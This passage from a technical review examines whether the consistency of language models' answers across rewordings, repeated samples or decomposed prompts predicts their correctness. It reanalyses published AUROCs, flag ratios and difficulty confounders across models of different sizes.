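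On SimpleQA and HumanEval, the gap varies from model to model, but each model's gap is the same on all three measures to within 0.001. For Gemma 3 27B on SimpleQA, it is 0.036 on all three. On FActScore, the gaps differ between measures, but for at least 14 of the 16 models they match the same model's gaps on the MMLU statistics questions to within 0.001. GPT-4.1 loses 0.041, 0.012 and 0.021 on both benchmarks, although FActScore involves writing biographies and the MMLU questions involve choosing a letter from A to D.

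The three measures respond differently to a change in scores, so two methods measured separately would not normally differ by the same constant on all three. C3's own rows show no such pattern. Whatever the reason for the pattern, the "Paraphrasing" rows can't support a conclusion in either direction. That includes their averages (0.547 to 0.841) and the apparent finding that resampling works slightly better than rewording.

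### Accuracy and consistency across 34 models

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. For every model on every benchmark, the researchers compared accuracy with the share of questions that got the same answer in every wording. Among models of up to 15 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.51, so the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. Among models of 16 to 150 billion, it was 0.79. The researchers conclude that consistency becomes a meaningful indicator in more advanced models.

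The negative correlation may be largely due to models that chose the same option regardless of the question. Six of the models, all small, have almost identical scores near chance: 22% on ARC-C, 25% on HellaSwag, 23% on MMLU, 27% on OpenBookQA, and within a point of each other on the remaining two benchmarks. That would happen if each model picked the same option every time, because its score would then be the share of questions for which that option is correct. Such a model would be perfectly consistent but right only about a quarter of the time, so six of them on six benchmarks would put 36 points in the high-consistency, low-accuracy corner of the plot.

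The positive correlation among larger models is partly unavoidable, because high accuracy limits how many questions can be unstable. Every unstable question has at least one wrong answer, so a model that gets 95% of its answers right across six wordings of each question must be stable on at least 70% of the questions. At 99% accuracy, the minimum is 94%.

A correlation of this kind can also be high when stability is useless for judging a single answer. For example, one model might be 70% accurate and stable on 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, while another is 95% accurate and stable on 96% of each. The more accurate model is more consistent, but within either model, stability predicts correctness no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

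The benchmarks add to the problem because each point in the plot is one model on one benchmark. The best models get about 95% of SciQ's science questions right and under 75% of RACE's reading-comprehension questions, and RACE is also where the models were least consistent. So a single model plotted on all six benchmarks would probably show a positive correlation. The 0.79 correlation is good evidence that larger models are stable where they are accurate, but it doesn't show that their stable answers are more trustworthy than their unstable ones. Showing that would require splitting each model's answers into right and wrong.

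### Agreement between ways of prompting

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does make this split, but with a different kind of check. Its questions need several facts in sequence, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Each model first answers directly, then answers again with a plan that breaks the question into steps. In this example, the steps are to list the founding members, find their capitals and pick the northernmost. The researchers checked every plan by hand. In the "assistive" version the model sees all the steps at once, and in the "incremental" version it answers them one at a time. If the final answer differs from the direct one, the researchers treat the direct answer as unreliable.

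Madhwal and colleagues tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six datasets. The plans made most of the smaller models considerably more accurate, but they had little effect on the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 and sometimes reduced it. The researchers argue that plans for frontier models become more useful for checking answers than for improving them, because disagreement becomes a precise sign of error.

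Part of their evidence is what they call the reliability multiplier, the number of right answers that agree across the two prompts divided by the number that don't. It is between about 0.5 and 2 for the smallest model, Mistral 7B, and reaches 42 for GPT-5.1 and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Mintaka, a set of trivia-style questions. But the multiplier only counts right answers. If 98% of a model's right answers and 98% of its wrong answers agreed across the prompts, the multiplier would be 49, but agreement wouldn't help tell which answers were right. The multiplier is equivalent to r, since r = 1/(1 + multiplier), and doesn't depend on w.

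Their AUROCs take both into account. The table gives the assistive-version AUROCs for the three models the paper discusses in most detail.

| Dataset | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| CRAG | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| FRAMES | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Mintaka | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| MuSiQue | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

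GPT-5.1 scores below Llama 70B on all six datasets and below the 8-billion-parameter Qwen on four. On this measure, agreement is no better a guide to correctness in this frontier model than in much weaker ones, and is probably slightly worse. But some of these differences rest on very few errors. GPT-5.1, for example, got only about 19 Bamboogle questions wrong.

The CRAG results, from 163 factual questions, show how the researchers' claim can hold even as AUROC falls. The paper reports enough figures to calculate both flagged shares.

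| | Qwen3 8B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of direct answers | 20% | 65% |
| Wrong answers with a flag | 89% | 40% |
| Right answers with a flag | about 48% | about 7% |
| Flag ratio | about 2 | about 5 |
| Miss rate | 11% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.67 |

A flag on one of Qwen's answers adds very little information, because about 88% of its flagged answers are wrong and so are 80% of all its answers. With GPT-5.1, about three-quarters of flagged answers are wrong, compared with 35% overall, as the optimistic argument predicts. But most of GPT-5.1's errors are now stable, and about a quarter of its unflagged answers are wrong. Madhwal and colleagues report, as a limit of their method, that frontier models can repeat the same wrong answer under both prompts on hard datasets. Asking GPT-5.1 whether it was sure did better on CRAG, with an AUROC of 0.74, and counting an answer as flagged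 if either method flagged it raised the AUROC to 0.81.

The fall in AUROC may also overstate how much the check has declined because, unlike a paraphrase, a plan gives the model a method for solving the problem. Llama 70B got 45.5% of Bamboogle questions right directly and 72.4% with the assistive plan, so many of its disagreements must have come from the second answer correcting the first. The assistive plan changed GPT-5.1's accuracy by about three points at most, so GPT-5.1's results are closer to those of a paraphrase check, and some of Llama's lead in AUROC may come from the plan.

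The disagreements of frontier models are more encouraging for the optimists. In the cases that the researchers analysed, the direct and assistive answers were both wrong 67% of the time. Since neither prompt produced the right answer, the model usually hadn't slipped on a fact it knew. At least in these models, disagreement mostly reflects missing knowledge, as the optimists expect.

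## Do wrong answers become stable as fast as right ones?

Both sides expect a better model to give stable answers to more questions, but they disagree about whether its remaining wrong answers become stable as fast as its right ones. Flagging an answer as unstable will become better evidence of an error if wrong answers stabilize more slowly, but not if they stabilize equally fast. Testing this requires real rewordings, models of several strengths, and the share of answers flagged, reported separately for right and wrong answers.

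Faghih and colleagues published such shares in the appendix to their study, which aimed to show how much instability an accuracy score can hide. They did not calculate flag ratios or AUROCs, so the ones in this section come from arithmetic on their published percentages.

Their samples had 989 questions from GSM8K, 152 from MATH-500, 1,129 from SimpleQA and 511 from TruthfulQA. GSM8K questions had an average of 8.4 surviving rewordings each, so an unstable answer had many chances to change. For the two factual benchmarks, four language models marked each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a mark counted only if at least three of the four agreed. GPT-4.1's TruthfulQA results cover only 405 questions, probably because the markers disagreed on the rest.

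### How often a strong model still varies

The pessimistic case is strongest when a model gives stable answers to almost every question. GPT-4.1, one of the most accurate models in the study, is not close to that level of stability on most of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Questions with varying answers (main results) | The same, worked out from the appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 29.7% | 39% |
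| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 21.0% | 30% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 15.1% | 27% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 7.7% | 10% |

The last column averages the flagged shares of right and wrong answers, weighted by how common each is. It should match the column before it but doesn't, so the two sets of figures must cover different answers or count variation differently. In both sets, GPT-4.1's answers still vary often enough for a stability check to flag some of them.

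MATH-500 comes nearest to a ceiling effect, but GPT-4.1 got only eight of its problems wrong. That is too few to compare right and wrong answers, so the evidence for mathematics has to come from GSM8K.

### Six sizes of Qwen3 on GSM8K

The table shows the Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Right answers with a flag | Wrong answers with a flag | Flag ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
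| 0.6 billion | 62.7% | 64.1% | 66.3% | 1.0 | 0.51 |
| 1.7 billion | 83.1% | 43.6% | 63.1% | 1.4 | 0.60 |
| 4 billion | 90.8% | 34.7% | 53.9% | 1.6 | 0.60 |
| 8 billion | 93.2% | 33.2% | 49.2% | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 14 billion | 94.6% | 28.0% | 41.5% | 1.5 | 0.57 |
| 32 billion | 94.2% | 28.0% | 41.1% | 1.5 | 0.57 |

Right and wrong answers become stable at nearly the same rate between 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Over that range, the flagged share falls by 36% for right answers and 35% for wrong ones. The flag ratio therefore stays at about 1.5, and a flag is about as good evidence of an error in the largest model as in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. In the smallest model, a flag is almost no evidence of an error.

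The flag ratio does not rise past the second-smallest model, although the optimists expected it to. The pessimists were right that more errors would go unflagged (the miss rate rises from 34% to 59%), but a flag still helps distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

AUROC falls when the flagged shares of right and wrong answers shrink in proportion, because the gap between them shrinks too. If wrong answers were still flagged 1.5 times as often as right ones in stronger models, AUROC would be ½ + r/4, where r is the flagged share of right answers. That is 0.525 when r is 10% and about 0.51 when r is 5%.

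The practical benefit is small. The 32-billion-parameter model gets 5.8% of all its answers wrong, compared with 4.8% of its stable answers. To get that one-point improvement, a supervisor would have to set aside the unstable answers, about 280 of 970, which would remove 23 of the 56 errors.

Small models can also have a high miss rate. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested small models on medical questions with five prompt styles. Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option in all five styles on 77 of 200 MedQA questions. Its accuracy on the study's datasets ranged from 33% to 43.5%, so those 77 make up between 57% and 68% of its MedQA errors. However, each question had only a few options, which makes repeating a mistake easier than on GSM8K.

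### What counts as a flag in these figures

The GSM8K figures are consistent only if a flag means that the model got some rewordings right and others wrong. The 32-billion-parameter model answered at least one rewording correctly for 96.7% of questions and all of them correctly for 67.9%. The difference, 28.8% of questions, equals the overall flagged share that the table implies.

The flag also seems to leave out the original wording. Of the questions that this model got wrong in the original wording, 46.4% had at least one rewording with a right answer, but only 41.1% were flagged. The other 5.3% must be questions that the model got right in every rewording. A supervisor who compared the answers to the rewordings with the original answer would notice those cases.

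Including the original raises the AUROC by nearly 0.03 for every Qwen3 model except the smallest. The largest goes from 0.57 to 0.59, and the trend with size stays the same.

Including the original wording makes more difference to the GPT models. With it, AUROC on GSM8K is 0.63 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. With the rewordings alone, AUROC falls from 0.61 for GPT-3.5 to 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for GPT-4.1. Most of this apparent decay came from seven questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in the original wording and right in every rewording.

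### The same models with reasoning mode on

| Parameters | Right answers with a flag | Wrong answers with a flag | Flag ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 45.4% | 58.6% | 1.3 | 0.57 |
| 1.7 billion | 35.9% | 62.2% | 1.7 | 0.63 |
| 4 billion | 23.4% | 58.7% | 2.5 | 0.68 |
| 8 billion | 23.9% | 47.5% | 2.0 | 0.62 |
| 14 billion | 22.2% | 45.5% | 2.0 | 0.62 |
| 32 billion | 25.1% | 54.5% | 2.2 | 0.65 |

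These figures support the optimists more. Turning reasoning on raises AUROC by 0.03 to 0.08 at every size. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of right answers that are flagged falls by almost half, while the share of wrong answers that are flagged hardly changes. Excluding the 32-billion-parameter model's flagged answers now lowers its error rate from 4.6% to 2.8%.

The trend between the smallest and largest models is uneven, and the peak at 4 billion parameters may be due to chance, since the larger models got only about 40 to 45 questions wrong.

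Althoubi found the opposite with repeated samples, where turning reasoning on made agreement a slightly worse guide to correctness. The conflict may be due to how Faghih and colleagues define a flag. With reasoning on, the wrong answers in Althoubi's samples matched one another more often. A flag on GSM8K wouldn't reflect that change, because it depends only on whether each answer is right.

### GPT models on common misconceptions

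TruthfulQA ought to suit the pessimists, since stability was useless as a sign of truth in the early OPT results on it.

| Model | Accuracy | Right answers with a flag | Other answers with a flag | Flag ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 1.1 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 28.6% | 51.2% | 1.8 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 22.7% | 54.2% | 2.4 | 0.66 |

Right answers are steadier in the more accurate models, and other answers are slightly less steady. This is the study's clearest example of the pattern the optimists predict.

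"Other answers" includes refusals, which complicates the comparison. GPT-4o declined to answer 31% of the questions and GPT-4.1 about 10%. If a model refuses one wording of a question and gives a false answer to the next, the question is flagged even though the model never gave the right answer. Leaving out questions flagged only for this reason lowers the AUROC to between 0.45 and 0.50 for GPT-3.5 and between 0.60 and 0.63 for GPT-4.1, so it is still higher for the newer model.

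Qwen3 improves too, but less regularly. With reasoning off, AUROC goes from 0.47 for the smallest model to 0.57 at 8 billion parameters and 0.55 at 32 billion. With reasoning on, it goes from 0.44 to 0.68, although the 0.68 comes from only 275 questions, about half of the original sample.

### Different wrong answers under one label

On SimpleQA, right answers are flagged as unstable more often than other answers in nearly every model. For GPT-4.1-mini, 44.2% of right answers and 22.6% of the others are flagged, which gives an AUROC of 0.39, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. Taken at face value, this would mean that an unstable answer from this model is more likely to be right than a stable one.

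This result comes from the way answers are labeled. Suppose a model is asked who won an obscure prize and names a different wrong person for each wording. All of its answers are labeled "incorrect", so Faghih and colleagues count them as stable, even though they plainly disagree. GPT-4.1-mini got 80% of the original questions wrong and refused very few, so much of its apparent stability could be of this kind. The SimpleQA shares therefore don't show how well a paraphrase check works, and the TruthfulQA shares have the same problem to a lesser degree.

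The GSM8K shares have the same limitation, since they are based on right and wrong verdicts. For GSM8K, the study also reports how often two rewordings get different numerical answers, which can be used to see how much the shares miss.

Let A be a model's average accuracy over the rewordings, D the chance that two random rewordings differ in correctness, and V the chance that they get different numbers. Both answers are wrong with probability (1 − A) − D/2. They are both wrong and also different with probability V − D. So the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match is

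1 − (V − D) / [(1 − A) − D/2]

For the smallest Qwen3 model with reasoning off, A is 0.583, D is 0.23 and V is 0.42. The formula gives 1 − 0.19/0.302, or 37%. The results for the six sizes are:

| Parameters | Chance that two wrong answers match |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 37% |
| 1.7 billion | 52% |
| 4 billion | 64% |
| 8 billion | 73% |
| 14 billion | 69% |
| 32 billion | 70% |

The published inputs have only two decimal places, so the last three figures could each be off by about 15 points. But the rise from the smallest models to the larger ones is too big for rounding to explain. Wrong answers converge as Qwen3 models grow, at least up to about 8 billion parameters, and this time the evidence comes from actual rewordings. Reasoning has a similar effect on the smallest model, raising its figure from 37% to 56%, which agrees with Althoubi.

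A check that compared the numbers themselves would therefore flag more errors than the GSM8K tables show, and probably many more for the weak models. If it caught every error of the smallest model, that model's AUROC would be about 0.67 instead of 0.51. So the improvement from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters in the first Qwen3 table may come from the labels alone. A check on the numbers quite possibly works best on the smallest models and gets worse as models grow.

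### Rewordings that change the question

Another fault in the data works against the strong models. If a rewording accidentally asks for a different number, a model that answers it properly is marked wrong, because the answer key belongs to the original question. If the model also answered the original correctly, that right answer is then flagged by mistake. Faulty rewordings therefore inflate the flagged share of right answers but barely affect that of wrong answers, since those are marked wrong on both versions.

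GSM8K had the most disputed rewordings. Human annotators disagreed with the automatic verdict on about 8% of the GSM8K rewordings they checked, compared with 2% on TruthfulQA. Disputed rewordings don't all change the correct answer, but with 8.4 rewordings per question, even a small share that do could affect many questions. If 3% of all GSM8K rewordings asked for a different number, and these were spread at random, 23% of questions would have at least one (1 − 0.97^8.4).

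That would account for most of the flags on strong models' right answers. On GSM8K, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and the two largest Qwen3 models all have between 26% and 28% of their right answers flagged. The figures are so similar across such different models that they seem to reflect the rewordings more than the models. On MATH-500, the same five models range from 8% to 16%.

Faghih and colleagues also tried a stricter filter, which kept a rewording only if GPT-5 labeled it as having the same meaning as the original. Agreement with the human annotators rose to about 97.7%. The table shows how often the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across the rewordings.

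| Model | Original filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 17.7% | 18.8% |

The filter removes between 29% and 49% of the strong models' mismatches and almost none of the weak models'. The researchers conclude that the overall pattern doesn't depend on the filter. That is fair for their purpose, but the uneven removal matters a good deal when comparing strong models with weak ones.

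When the original wording is included, 46% of Qwen3 32B's wrong answers are flagged. If faultless rewordings led to flags on only 10% of its right answers, the flag ratio would be 4.6 and the AUROC 0.68, close to what Zhang and colleagues measured on much newer models. The 10% is a guess, but it shows how flawed rewordings could keep the ratio flat at 1.5 despite a real improvement.

People running the check are likely to use machine-written rewordings, which would have the same faults, so 0.57 to 0.59 is still a realistic figure for the check in practice, although it is a poor measure of how stable the model is.

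### Two figures for the same quantity

The study's appendix gives two figures for how often a model answered every GSM8K rewording correctly. For Qwen3 32B, they are 67.9% and 86.0%. If the higher figure is right, the check would flag only about 9% of right answers instead of 28%, which would make it look much better.

The higher figure contradicts the study's other results. On average, 93.9% of a question's rewordings got the more common verdict, right or wrong, and 6.1% got the rarer one. At most half of a question's rewordings can get the rarer verdict, so at least 12.2% of questions must have both right and wrong answers. But 96.7% of questions had at least one rewording answered correctly, so if 86.0% had all of them answered correctly, only 10.7% could have both. The higher figure for GPT-4.1 fails the same check. The lower figures are consistent with the other results and match the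 flagged shares used here.

### Models from late 2025 and 2026

No model in that study is newer than August 2025. Published studies don't seem to give the same shares for several sizes or generations of more recent models, so the trend is unmeasured for the models that matter most to this question.

Zhang and colleagues come closest, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They flag a question when its agreement score falls below 0.8. The score is based on entropy, so if one of four answers differs, it drops to 0.59. In most cases, any disagreement therefore triggers a flag, as in the GSM8K figures. Their flag ratio is 5.3, far above Qwen3's 1.5. The comparison is loose because they asked finance questions, pooled ten kinds of change and had fewer variants of each question, but it suggests that a flag can still be strong evidence of an error in a frontier model.

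For paraphrase alone, they report only the share of all answers that were both wrong and highly consistent, which was 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.3% for GPT-5.5. When they repeated the question with varied reasoning prompts, the figures were 5.0% and 4.9%. Rewording left at least as many stable errors as repetition did, but a miss rate can't be calculated without the total number of errors in each condition.

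The evidence is mixed on whether recent models are stable almost everywhere. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models each gave the same yes-or-no verdict to both wordings of at least nine out of ten moral scenarios. That is a tiny sample, and moral questions have no answer key. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a ceiling effect for Claude Sonnet 4.5 working as an agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps. Claude was both consistent and correct on 68% of tasks, and the paper's adjusted correlation between consistency and correctness was 0.01. The study repeated identical inputs and compared the sequences of actions, so it did not test rewording.

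The broadest recent data come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study of 15 models, up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents did 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times in its original wording and also received five rewordings of it.

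They found that larger models were often no more consistent from run to run than smaller ones, and sometimes less, which goes against the first step of the pessimistic argument. However, their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes it. The score is 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails, so a small model that can't do most of the tasks will score well.

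Rabanser and colleagues don't show whether stability separates success from failure. They measure the effect of rewording as accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, so a task that an agent fails only after rewording cancels out one that it solves only after rewording. The AUROC they report is for the agents' ratings of their own confidence, not for stability. It has generally improved in recent models on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse.

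Their rewordings are also looser than those of Faghih and colleagues. In one GAIA-style example, the agent must find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version includes the answers to two steps of the task, that the tower is in France and that the city is Paris.

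## Does the trend depend on how hard the questions are?

Both sides could be right if, as models improve, stability becomes a better sign of correctness on questions within their ability and a worse one on questions beyond it. An average over a benchmark with both kinds of question could then rise, fall or stay flat depending on their proportions, which might explain why the studies disagree.

### C3 by model size and benchmark

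The appendix to the study by Wu and colleagues gives AUROCs for each model, which allows a first test. To compute their score, C3, they add a neutral sentence before the question instead of rewording it. The table shows C3's AUROC for five Llama 3 models, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Benchmark | 1B | 3B | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
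| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| MMLU statistics | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Between the smallest and largest models, C3's AUROC rises by 0.22 on FActScore and falls by 0.27 on SimpleQA. Self-consistency's AUROC also rises on FActScore, from 0.70 to 0.91, and falls on SimpleQA, from 0.80 to 0.64. Self-consistency gives guessing a low score, yet it improves nearly as much as C3 on FActScore and slightly more on SVAMP. This reduces the earlier concern that C3 improves with size only because it gives guessing high scores.

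The decline on SimpleQA is not peculiar to Llama.

| Family, smallest model to largest | C3 on SimpleQA | Self-consistency on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, mini, full | 0.85, 0.86, 0.74 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 12B, 27B | 0.83, 0.83, 0.75 | 0.79, 0.78, 0.68 |
| Mistral Small, Medium, Large | 0.75, 0.81, 0.82 | 0.75, 0.72, 0.76 |

In the GPT-4.1 and Gemma families, AUROC is also lower for the largest model than for the smallest, while in Mistral it rises for C3 and barely changes for self-consistency. On SVAMP, the largest model in each of the four families has a higher C3 AUROC than the smallest.

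SimpleQA is the hardest of the six benchmarks for these models and SVAMP is one of the easier ones, so the results on these two fit the compromise. HumanEval doesn't fit. Most of the models solve most of its problems, yet C3 does worse on the largest Llama than on any of the others. The statistics questions don't fit either, since C3 is close to useless on them for every model except the largest.

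### How few SimpleQA questions the small models get right

The high SimpleQA figures for the smallest Llama models deserve little weight. The 1-billion-parameter model seems to have answered only one or two of the 200 sampled questions correctly. With self-consistency, the area under its precision–recall curve for finding right answers is 0.010. A useless score gives an area about equal to the share of answers that are right, and a better score gives a larger area, so that share is probably no more than about 1%. The model's AUROC of 0.94 with C3 therefore shows only that one or two right answers happened to be steadier than most of the wrong ones.

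The same method gives rough accuracies for the larger models. Their stated confidence was nearly useless on SimpleQA, and its areas suggest that they got about 7% (8B), 15% (70B) and 40% (405B) of the questions right. At those accuracies, the AUROCs of the 70B and 405B models each have a standard error of about 0.04, so the fall from 0.89 to 0.67 between them is too large to be due to chance.

One explanation is that a small model has learned only the most famous facts and guesses at everything else, so its few right answers are easy to tell from its wrong ones. A much larger model has learned many more facts, but it has also learned many others only partly. It may connect a singer with the right record but the wrong year, and give that year however the question is phrased. The study doesn't show whether this happened.

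How hard a question is depends on the model. The smallest Llama can answer almost none of the 200 questions, while the largest can answer a good share of them. Testing models of different sizes on one benchmark therefore changes both model size and question difficulty.

### Mastered, brittle, biased and unlearned questions

Wu and colleagues also average each question's accuracy and C3 over their 16 main models, then split the questions at the median of each measure.

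| | C3 above the median | C3 below the median |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy above the median** | Mastered | Brittle |
| **Accuracy below the median** | Biased | Unlearned |

A stability check works on mastered questions, which models answer correctly and consistently, and on unlearned ones, which they answer wrongly and inconsistently. It raises false alarms on brittle questions, where answers are right but change with the wording, and misses errors on biased questions, where answers are wrong but stay the same. The two sides disagree about how many biased questions will remain as models improve.

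According to the study, SimpleQA questions are mostly unlearned, while SVAMP and FActScore have a balance of mastered and unlearned ones. CommonsenseQA and HumanEval are largely mastered, though HumanEval has a long tail of brittle problems. The researchers suspect that models solve some of these brittle problems by matching surface patterns, perhaps because the problems leaked into the training data. The statistics questions are mostly mastered, with a cluster of biased ones.

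The method can't show how common biased questions are overall, because it splits accuracy and C3 at their medians. Mastered and brittle questions make up the half with above-median accuracy, while mastered and biased questions make up the half with above-median C3. The numbers of brittle and biased questions must therefore be equal, apart from ties. The plot shows only where each kind is concentrated.

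The averages also combine models from Llama 1B to GPT-4.1, so they don't show which questions change category as models grow. Because C3 gives guessing a high score, the models may have guessed on some of the "biased" questions.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) separated difficulty from model size in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They investigated whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically, splitting each model's error into a part that repeats (bias) and a part that varies (variance).

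For multiple-choice questions, they put ten different sets of example questions in front of each question and drew three answers with each set. Their measurements therefore reflect changes in context and random sampling, but not rewording. Their main formula uses logarithms of probabilities. A simpler version, which they say gives similar results, is easier to follow. Let f be the share of answers that pick a given option, and let y be 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Then

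error = Σ(y − f)² + (1 − Σf²)

where the sums run over the options. Σ(y − f)² is the squared bias, which measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. 1 − Σf² is the variance, which is also the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

Suppose a model picks the right option with probability θ and otherwise always picks the same wrong one. The squared bias is 2(1 − θ)² and the variance is 2θ(1 − θ). The incoherence is θ, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0. Over a set of such questions, incoherence is the chance that a second try is right, given that the first was wrong.

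Hägele and colleagues applied this to the Qwen3 models, with reasoning mode on, using 5,700 questions from the broad exam benchmark MMLU. They grouped the questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them. They used reasoning length as a measure of difficulty because accuracy was lower on questions with longer reasoning.

Larger models were more accurate in every group of questions. On the easy questions, their remaining errors were also more repeatable. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the researchers call this trend noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly in the hardest group. The researchers also found this pattern on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and in Gemma 3 models. Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest MMLU questions.

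This is almost the reverse of the compromise. It suggests that a strong model's errors on easy questions will be the most likely to pass a stability check, while many of its errors on hard questions will still vary across paraphrases.

However, incoherence doesn't measure how well stability separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives the right answer half the time on every question has an incoherence of 50%, but its right answers are as unsteady as its wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. Another model might always answer half the questions correctly and, on the rest, scatter its answers evenly over three wrong options. Its incoherence is only 33%, yet stability separates its right and wrong answers perfectly. If right answers to hard questions are also unsteady, a stability check could work badly on those questions even though the model rarely repeats the same wrong answer.

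Sorting questions by the length of the largest Qwen3 model's reasoning may also exaggerate the contrast. In every model tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, longer reasoning went with higher incoherence, so this method tends to put the questions that the largest model answered inconsistently into the hardest group. That would raise the largest model's incoherence in that group and lower it in the easy ones. Reasoning lengths are correlated across model sizes, which limits the problem.

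### The conflict with growing stable error

Tan and colleagues found that the share of errors repeated in every sample rose with each increase in model size. The result for easy MMLU questions and the estimate from GSM8K both agree with this. On GSM8K, larger Qwen3 models' wrong answers matched one another more often. The result for the hardest questions shows the opposite trend.

Reasoning may explain some of the difference. Tan and colleagues asked for short facts from models without a reasoning mode, so two attempts had far fewer steps at which to diverge than in a long chain of thought. When Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each GPQA question by reasoning length, the longer half had much higher incoherence than the shorter half but differed only slightly in accuracy. Llama 3, the exception in Hägele and colleagues' results, is also one of the two model families that Tan and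 colleagues tested.

This seems to contradict Althoubi's finding that turning reasoning on made wrong answers match more often, but allowing a model to reason more is different from observing that it reasoned for a long time. Hägele and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning within a given budget may be a sign that the question is hard for the model, and that difficulty may be what makes the answers vary.

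### Difficulty as a confounder

Difficulty can also create a link between stability and correctness where there is otherwise none. Models tend to be less stable and less accurate on hard questions. In a set of easy and hard questions, stable answers will be right more often because more of them are to easy questions.

Suppose a model answers 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones. It gets 95% of the easy ones right and is stable on 90% of them. It gets 30% of the hard ones right and is stable on 40% of them. Suppose also that stability is unrelated to correctness within each group.

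| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable answers that are right | 684 of 720 (95%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 708 of 800 (88.5%) |
| Unstable answers that are right | 76 of 80 (95%) | 36 of 120 (30%) | 112 of 200 (56%) |

Overall, the stable answers are 32.5 percentage points more accurate, and the AUROC is 0.68. Within either group, it is 0.5.

The check still helps someone who can't tell which questions are hard, because it picks out many of the hard ones. It adds nothing for someone who already knows which are hard, or whose questions are all hard. People who need a check because they can't answer the questions themselves may often be in that situation.

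Confounding can also produce a trend. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 questions are easy for a stronger model and 50 are hard, with the same percentages as before within each group. The change in mix alone lowers the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.60, which makes the check seem to have decayed.

### Agents on easy and hard tasks

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* has the data to test for this effect. The study tested four models on 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several documents. Each model attempted every question ten times, in the same wording, by searching for and retrieving documents. The study calls a question consistent if the model's ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they followed four or more.

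Difficulty is measured by the average accuracy of all four models on each task. There were 132 easy tasks (80% or more), 32 medium ones and 36 hard ones (below 40%). The last three columns show accuracy on consistent tasks minus accuracy on inconsistent ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Consistent tasks | Inconsistent tasks | Gap, easy | Gap, medium | Gap, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | +16.5 | +34.3 | −4.2 |
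| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | +6.8 | +15.0 | +8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | −0.5 | +6.4 | −5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | +11.2 | +6.7 | −5.6 |

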